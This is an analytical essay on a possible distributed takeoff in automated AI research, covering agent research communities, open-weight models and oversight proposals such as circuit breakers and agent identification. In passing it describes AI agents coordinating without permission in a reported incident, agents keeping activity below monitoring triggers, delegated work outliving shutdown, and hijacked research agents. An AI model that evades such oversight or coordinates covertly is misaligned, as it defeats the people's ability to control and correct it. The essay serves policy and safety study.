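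The agents had some ideas that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and spent less than half of their budget for model use. When their own automated reviews found serious problems, they mostly added caveats instead of trying something else. The test was small, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Still, an agent that can't tell whether its work is good will have trouble improving it. An article in Der Spiegel (2026) warns that an open-ended loop could stop after one round for this reason.

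### Stage two: shared records that let results accumulate

The closest thing to stage two so far took place on alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss preprints. From August 19 to November 12, 2026, agents from 35 laboratories ran experiments and shared their work there. Each laboratory chose its own models, topics and budget, according to Soha's Vietnamese article *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026). This experiment is unusually relevant because most others with cooperating agents have had a single owner. However, the laboratories reported their own level of human involvement.

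The agents published 936 studies with code and data, and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms, according to iXBT's *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). They published failed experiments and publicly withdrew mistaken claims. One laboratory started a journal whose authors, editors and reviewers were agents, and the reviewers reran the code.

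In a blind comparison, two AI judges gave the agents' papers 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour and recent human papers 7.00. The agents' higher score may partly reflect careful writing, since reviewers who read only the text often missed errors in the code. In 156 cases, reviewers tested important criticisms by rerunning the code and comparing the data, which reversed the main conclusion in 77 of them. Because these cases involved serious criticisms, the reversal rate of about half can't be applied to all the studies, but the shared record still needed a lot of checking.

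The agents were also less original. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that 20% of the agents' papers introduced a new method, concept or type of problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. Without human direction, the agents tended to study small open-weight models and minor variations on existing tests.

A lack of original ideas wouldn't necessarily prevent a takeoff, because much of the progress in the NanoGPT speedrun came from applying published work. The agents' preference for citing studies from their own group may matter more, because hundreds of agents could post on the same site and still form separate communities that learn little from each other.

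Stage two will probably stall if agents produce claims faster than anyone can check them. People had to sort through the alphaXiv studies to decide which ones deserved attention. Researchers are building other places for agents to share work. At Harvard's ClawInstitute, agents criticise one another's ideas and test them with scientific tools (Harvard Gazette, *Harvard researchers create social network for AI scientists to collaborate*). *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) introduces MoltJournal, a journal for agents, and warns that rules that work for human scientists may not work for them. None of these projects has yet shown that separate owners who share work make faster progress than owners who don't.

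### Stage three: open-weight models improved by their users' agents

Agents are getting better at improving open-weight models. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 468* that Locus, a system from the start-up Intology, scored 44.7% on PostTrainBench, which tests this skill. Locus outscored every frontier agent in the comparison. It also beat the human baseline, but only with a huge amount of compute, which most users of open models don't have.

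Records of agents' research can help train the next model. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-source models, the developers simulated a research community. They gave each agent a name, temperament and speciality, and had the group work on shared open problems, including some like Karpathy's. The agents had to cooperate while competing for credit, and the developers saved complete records of their work as training data.

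One team owned that simulation, but real communities could supply similar records. The organisers of the alphaXiv experiment have published its papers, code, reviews and messages, so any developer could train on them. To show that the training helped, the developer would have to give the models from before and after it the same research problem and budget, and compare the results.

Users' discoveries mostly have no way to reach the next release. Suppose a start-up's agents improve a copy of Kimi K3. Within months a new release may overtake that copy, and only the start-up's methods and data will still be useful. A developer with a large cluster would have to find those methods, test them at full size and build them into a new model. Moonshot did this with Muon, but humans had invented Muon and made it public. Autoscience's customers are paying for an advantage over their competitors, and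 may not want to publish what its agents find.

This stage would therefore most likely stall with thousands of separately improved copies and no way to bring their improvements back into the original. It would also stall if companies stopped releasing strong open-weight models.

### Stage four: shorter cycles

In stage four, better models would help many developers find improvements sooner, and those improvements would speed up the development of the next generation of models. There is no good evidence that this has begun across the field. METR measured a speed-up, but only at one company, Anthropic.

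The sign would also be slow to appear. Software efficiency now doubles about every seven and a half months. Suppose each doubling took 76% as long as the one before, as in the estimate by Chan and colleagues. Three doublings would then take 7.5, 5.7 and 4.3 months, or 17.5 months in total, compared with 22.5 at a steady pace. An observer would wait about a year and a half to see a five-month difference, and errors in measuring efficiency could easily hide it.

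The acceleration would probably stall at whichever step developers could not shorten any further, such as pre-training a new model. They could still revise existing models faster, but they might run out of useful changes to make.

### If laboratories absorb the public findings

The four stages assume that the benefits stay widely spread. In a mixed path, outsiders keep making discoveries, and the leading laboratories use them while keeping their own best methods secret. Progress then speeds up across the whole field, but most at the leading laboratories.

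One company with its own automated research system can overtake a community. Clauday's *Loop Daily* (2026) quotes Jeff Clune's report that the system at Recursive, a start-up, trained Karpathy's small model 1.3 times as fast as the best solution from a community of people and agents, and 1.8 times as fast as the original program. The community's solution must therefore have been about 1.4 times as fast as the original, so Recursive added nearly as much as the community had in months of work. Recursive is publishing its discoveries, so the community can build on them, but a company that wanted to protect its lead could keep such results private.

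This path best fits the situation in late 2026. Public research continues to grow and open models are only months behind, but the clearest sign of acceleration comes from a laboratory that won't explain its methods. The takeoff could start out distributed and become lab-centred if the leading laboratories' own agents eventually found nearly everything before outsiders did. Outsiders could not easily tell when that happened, because only the laboratories know how much of their progress depends on public work.

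### If the open part closes

Secrecy could end the distributed path gradually. Empirical Health's *20+ YC startups have recently published machine learning research* cites a study of 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies worth at least $1 billion), which found that more than half had no qualifying scientific output. Empirical Health argues that small companies still contribute and lists 20 start-ups with papers at major conferences, but it has an interest in this conclusion because it is one of the 20. Six of them work in biology or health, where special data can make up for a lack of computing power, but better models of proteins or heart disease may do little to speed up AI research in general.

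Regulation could close it more suddenly. According to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, many decision makers already regard AI self-improvement as a red line that should trigger a strong response if crossed. A ban on new open-weight releases would block stage three but leave most of the first two stages intact. Such a ban would face opposition, as shown by an August 2026 open letter in favour of open-weight models, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *AI #179 Part 2*.

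A leading company might even use force to shut down the open part of the takeoff. In the discussion of open models below *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t*, Kokotajlo said that in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the leader would realistically strike first at rivals that seemed a real threat, including other companies. He thought that most rivals, and probably all, would not be threatening enough to provoke this.

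After a closure, outsiders' agents might publish more studies every month while falling further behind the frontier, so counts of agents, papers and downloads would be misleading. Better measures would be the age of the best open-weight model and how far it is behind the frontier.

### Telling the paths apart

A distributed takeoff could be hard to distinguish from ordinary fast progress, or from a takeoff hidden inside a laboratory. Several measurements together would help:

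| What to measure | Ordinary fast progress | Distributed takeoff | Hidden lab-centred takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from public methods on fixed hardware | Arrive at a steady pace | Arrive faster each round | Arrive at a steady pace |
| Source of the best new methods | People and agents in many places | Mostly agents with many different owners | Mostly unknown to outsiders |
| Leaders' new releases | Usually improve by familiar amounts | Improve faster, but rivals soon follow | Make large unexplained jumps, or stop |
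| Progress that followers are behind by | Roughly constant | Roughly constant or shrinking | Growing |
| Leaders' use of chips | Grows along with sales | Grows along with everyone else's | Shifts from customers to internal research |

One unusual measurement would not be enough, since a single large jump like Claude Mythos Preview could come from one good idea.

Economic data would probably arrive too late to show the early stages of a takeoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, but notes that research could accelerate inside laboratories before AI has much effect on the economy. The public might not notice the acceleration either. Dean Ball predicted in Hyperdimensional that commentators would dismiss even a dramatic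 acceleration as more of the same empty promises.

Tests of individual models could also miss a distributed takeoff. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a group of agents can suddenly begin to coordinate when they communicate and divide tasks better, even if no agent becomes more capable. *Distributional AGI Safety* recommends tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do and how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities, and looking for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily. These measures could reveal that a group had become powerful, but an observer would still need to know who owned the agents.

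A takeoff also isn't distributed if many developers own agents that all depend on one company's model. A thousand start-ups that rent Claude would speed up together whenever Anthropic released a better version. To find out how much developers depend on the leading companies' models, researchers could give one group of agents every available model and another group only open-weight ones, then compare their progress. Prime Intellect's offline speedrun, in which Claude Fable 5 did much better than Kimi K3, gives a rough first answer. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether outsiders were becoming less dependent on the leaders.

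Export controls cut off Fable 5 abroad for three weeks in June 2026, which allows another comparison. If foreign teams that relied on it slowed down while American teams did not, the foreign teams' earlier progress depended partly on Anthropic. But three weeks is a short time for research, and many teams could have switched to another model.

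## Who could oversee or slow it

The US government could cut foreign customers off from Fable 5 because one American company sold it. Most proposals for overseeing automated AI research also assume there are a few companies a government can question, inspect or give orders to.

### Proposals written for a few companies

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to slow or redirect it, and prepare for its effects. They think stronger duties make most sense for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or exceed some threshold of it.

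Under the reporting proposals, companies would tell governments and auditors what share of research AI systems do, how quickly algorithms are improving, how they divide spending among people, experiments and agents, and what has gone wrong with internal systems. A company can answer from its own records, but nobody keeps such records for a whole field. The organisers of the alphaXiv experiment could count the 936 studies that agents posted there, but not the research the same laboratories did elsewhere, and they couldn't say how much of it a developer later used in a new model.

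The companies don't report much yet either. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting of how much research the leading laboratories have automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much AI-generated ideas improve models.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that independent evaluators test a system before a company uses it internally, or work inside the company permanently, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. This requires an office to work in, a decision that the evaluators can delay, and enough evaluators. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that Congress give at least $84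 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The institute had earlier proposed a staff of 184 for CAISI. If all of them were evaluators, there would be about 37 for each of five leading companies. If a thousand people and organisations ran research agents, there would be only one evaluator for every five or six of them. Even with about five laboratories, a requirement to test models before release is effective only if CAISI can keep up with the releases, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

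Limits on the pace of progress are even harder to apply to a whole field. Suppose a rule lets each of ten developers improve AI software by 10% a quarter. If each builds on the previous one's published work, the software could improve 2.6-fold in that quarter without any of them breaking the rule. A limit on each new model's total improvement, including whatever its developer took from others, would prevent this, but only for developers the rule covered.

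More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI research. Fist and colleagues think the word is too vague and suggest setting thresholds for the riskiest research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to shift its chips and staff to safety research or to making existing AI more widely available. Wider availability could contribute to a distributed takeoff, because customers could use the extra capacity for their own automated research.

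Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Open models are only about three months behind, so a company that waited while others didn't could lose most of its lead. The leading companies would probably accept such a rule only if it also covered the developers behind them, including open-weight developers in China.

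There are also no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring or a pause, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, which has started a project on the subject.

Chan and colleagues' proposals for adapting to an explosion depend much less on who causes it, so they would be worth adopting whether the acceleration came from one laboratory or many. Governments could fund medical countermeasures, write emergency plans, and give citizens' groups access to AI systems that help them detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

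### Whom the rules cover

These were the main rules and proposals in December 2026:

| Rule or proposal | Status | Covers | Would mostly miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the largest models | Small changes to somebody else's model, and at least some research before release |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Everyone else |
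| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposed in Congress | Developers of the most advanced models | Networks with no company in charge, and foreign developers that release weights abroad |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed in Congress | Systems that cost over $100 million to train and earn at least $500 million a year | Cheaper systems, free ones and ones that a company uses only internally |
| National AI Charter Act | Outline only | AI companies of any size | Individuals and informal groups |

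The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, though it exempts many open-source models from some of the documentation. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents.

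Training Kimi K2 took less than a third of the computation set by that threshold, and training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth. The European Commission can add smaller models to the list, but it has to designate each one individually. Under its guidelines, somebody who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the original training computation. For Kimi K2, that would be about twice the computation used to train Covenant-72B. A thousand start-ups could each improve a copy of Kimi K2 with far less computation than that.

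Even the largest developers may be unsure what they have to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report an incident from May 2026, perhaps partly because it is unclear what the duty covers.

The White House Accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Its six signatories agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Neither Amazon, which released the best American open-weight model, nor any Chinese developer signed the accord.

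Of the bills in Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act deals most directly with automated research. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before internal use and before release. CAISI could limit how fast a company's capabilities grew and require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, and in the earlier example of an accelerating field, software efficiency doubled three times in 17.5 months.

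The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. According to Fist and colleagues, the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, but it would require developers to report on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and to disclose critical incidents within 72 hours. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a revised version of the bill treats recursive self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk.

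The FRONTIER Act leaves out most developers on purpose. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said it focused on only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The main duties in the June draft that led to the bill applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in yearly revenue (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). This spares universities and start-ups a lot of paperwork, and their models are usually less dangerous. But each threshold applies to a single developer or model, so many small developers could together make a lot of progress without any of them crossing one.

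Cost thresholds can miss large models too. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown of AI systems that meet two tests. Training the system must have cost over $100 million at US cloud prices, and an operator must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Kimi K2's final training would have cost about $6 million, assuming $3 per chip-hour and H100s running at 40% of their peak speed.

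Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would cover much smaller companies. Those worth less than $1 billion would need a charter from a new federal authority, and larger ones would need approval from Congress. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the outline doesn't define "AI company". Without a definition, it is unclear whether a start-up that runs Karpathy's loop overnight would need a charter.

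Several states have acted without Congress. Tam's *United States* lists a California law that has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, a New York law that takes effect in January 2027, and independent audits in Illinois from 2028. Fist and colleagues point out that neither the California nor the New York law requires disclosure specific to automated research.

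### Where a government could still intervene

#### Large compute providers

Five companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and many developers rent from them. A government could require these companies to check who their customers are, report unusually large rentals and suspend a particular research workload in an emergency. Fist and colleagues also propose that the US government track sales of American chips and help build a data centre where inspectors could verify what the chips were doing.

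This would work badly for small experiments. Prime Intellect's two-week project in May used the equivalent of only 42 chips running continuously, and a reporting threshold low enough to catch it would also catch many ordinary customers. Developers could spread larger jobs over several providers with low-communication training, and some universities and companies own chips. Sales records may also be wrong. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China.

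Compute providers have more leverage later, when someone needs a large cluster to test a discovery at full scale or use it in pre-training a new model. A government that controlled access to those clusters could slow the use of public discoveries in frontier models, even if it couldn't stop people from making the discoveries.

#### The decision to release weights

Before a developer releases a model's weights, one organisation controls them, and a regulator can demand tests, a delay or changes. After release, anyone with a copy can run the model, remove its safeguards and pass it on, even if the developer withdraws its own download link.

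A model's release is the best moment to intervene, but in a distributed field many developers release models. If ten developers have models with the same dangerous ability and nine hold theirs back, the tenth can still make that ability available to everyone. An American licensing law could stop Amazon from releasing a model, but it couldn't stop Moonshot from releasing one in China. A voluntary agreement would have to satisfy companies with very different commercial incentives for open release.

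#### Hosting and code-sharing platforms

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites, most famously Hugging Face, and share code on GitHub. These sites could verify uploaders, require safety tests for very capable models, and take down models or code that proved dangerous. They can also observe which models people download and which discoveries others build on, and could share that information with governments.

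A takedown would remove only the site's own copy. Everyone who clones a Git repository normally gets its full history, so a research record like Nvidia's Agora could survive on any participant's computer. People can also use platforms in other countries or send files directly to one another. The French company Mistral released several early models through BitTorrent, which needs no central host. A platform would also have trouble telling which of thousands of small code improvements mattered, because a more efficient training method may be a few lines long and look like any other change.

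#### Identifying agents

If agents carried reliable identification, a website could check who was responsible for one before letting it submit results, rent chips or buy services. Under the proposed Stop Rogue AI Act, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

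Identification would help most where agents with different owners interact. EinsteinArena could use it to stop one person from posing as many, which its computational puzzles only make harder. But an agent working on its owner's computer doesn't have to identify itself, and its owner can publish the results by hand. Communities could also choose not to require identification. Even with perfect identification, an overseer would know who owned an agent but not whether its latest discovery was dangerous.

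### Safeguards for groups of agents

Checking each agent separately may not be enough if a dangerous ability arises only when many of them work together. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) calls this a gap between verifying agents and assuring the safety of the whole system. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, proposes to close this gap with four layers of safeguards, in the hope that if one fails, the others won't fail for the same reason.

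Under market rules, agents would trade and cooperate inside a controlled environment, with every outside connection monitored. Each agent, and any agents it created, would have a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner. A tamper-proof log would record its actions. Agents would put up a deposit before taking on risky tasks and pay for any costs they caused others. For example, an agent that added data to a shared database might pay a high fee if 95% of the data was already there. A similar fee in a shared research record might have discouraged the crowding that Nvidia's researchers saw.

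The rules would also include circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges. These would trigger a response if there were a sudden rise in transactions between agents, in the number of new tools they created, or in one group's share of computing power. The response might begin with higher fees or slower connections for a few agents and end with a pause of all non-essential activity. In an emergency, operators could disable tools that agents use to modify themselves.

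**Minimum standards for agents.** Before entering, each agent would have to show that it resists manipulation and that an authorised person can stop it. Stopping it would also mean finding the work it had delegated to other agents, since that work could continue after the agent shut down.

Automated systems and trained people would monitor groups of agents for sudden jumps in what they can do. Some trigger points would stay secret, because agents could otherwise keep their activity just below them.

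Courts might hold a group of agents responsible as a single body, much as they hold a company liable for its employees' combined actions. Insurers would charge more to cover riskier agents, and regulators would stop any owner or group from gathering too much computing power.

The paper argues that this could make a network easier to govern than one very capable model, because overseers can watch messages and payments more easily than they can read a model's internal reasoning. It also acknowledges serious weaknesses. Agents are valuable because they affect the outside world, and every connection that lets them do so could let something dangerous out. Agents might also produce more decisions than human reviewers could check. Whoever controlled the identity register and the circuit breakers would have enormous power, and people or agents might capture them. Many of the measures don't exist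 yet.

These rules also need someone to run the market. A site like alphaXiv could adopt many of them for its own users, but their agents could leave. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) observes that an agent economy that forms on its own, with no barrier around it, is just agents taking part in the ordinary economy. Today's open research networks are much closer to that than to a controlled market.

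### Whether many developers would be safer

The main safety argument for a distributed takeoff is that it would prevent one company or government from becoming too powerful. Chan and colleagues note that courts, competitors and rival states could no longer restrain an organisation that could vastly out-think them all. Fist and colleagues worry about a growing gap between the models a company uses internally and those available to the public. They point to tobacco companies, which knew more than the public about the dangers of smoking and used their money and influence to deceive people. If many developers had similar models, it would be harder for one of them to exploit such an advantage.

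Outsiders can also examine anything they can download. AISI and Anthropic could test Z.ai's open-weight models themselves, while METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to study the company's research and couldn't publish much of the best evidence. When developers share their experiments, the public gets earlier warning of an acceleration, and people with no stake in the results can check them.

However, restraining a leading company takes more than having a model. A university with an older open-weight model and 50 chips would do little to restrain a company with a million chips. Rules meant to slow the leaders might not restore the balance of power either. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed rules to hold back every company except one it favours.

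Having many developers would also make a pause harder. A government can contact five chief executives, but with many developers, thousands of owners in dozens of countries would have to agree, and each would gain by continuing while the others stopped. Amodei already considers a complete pause infeasible, even though only a few companies lead the field, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

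Having more developers also increases the chance of a serious mistake. Suppose each has an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of a dangerous system. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is then about 5% with five developers and over 99% with 500. This example exaggerates the danger if small developers' systems are much less capable than the leading ones, but it becomes more realistic as that gap shrinks.

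Loss of control is already a practical concern. In the 2026 Hugging Face incident, agents that were meant to work in isolation coordinated without permission. Sarma and colleagues add that research agents have a trusted insider's access to a laboratory's code, data and models, so an attacker who took one over could subtly influence later AI systems. In a distributed field, a tampered method could spread to many developers through a shared record. More people could spot it, but no security team would be responsible for looking for it.

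Responsibility for an accident would also be harder to assign. One company might have trained the model, a second improved it, a volunteer written the agent's software and a stranger supplied the computer. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others, but a court would have to decide whose model it was after others had changed it. Comparing a group of agents to a company helps only if the group has an owner who can pay damages.

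Wide access is likely to be more dangerous in some fields than in others. In cybersecurity, defenders can find and repair flaws with the same AI that attackers use. In biology, as Chan and colleagues point out, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. A government might therefore reasonably accept open release of a model that is good at improving training code, but block one equally good at designing viruses. General-purpose models make this difficult because the same model may do both.

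The dangers of both kinds of takeoff could also occur together. If the leading laboratories kept their best methods secret while open models followed a few months behind, one company might become too powerful for anyone to restrain, and thousands of others would still have systems that nobody could recall.
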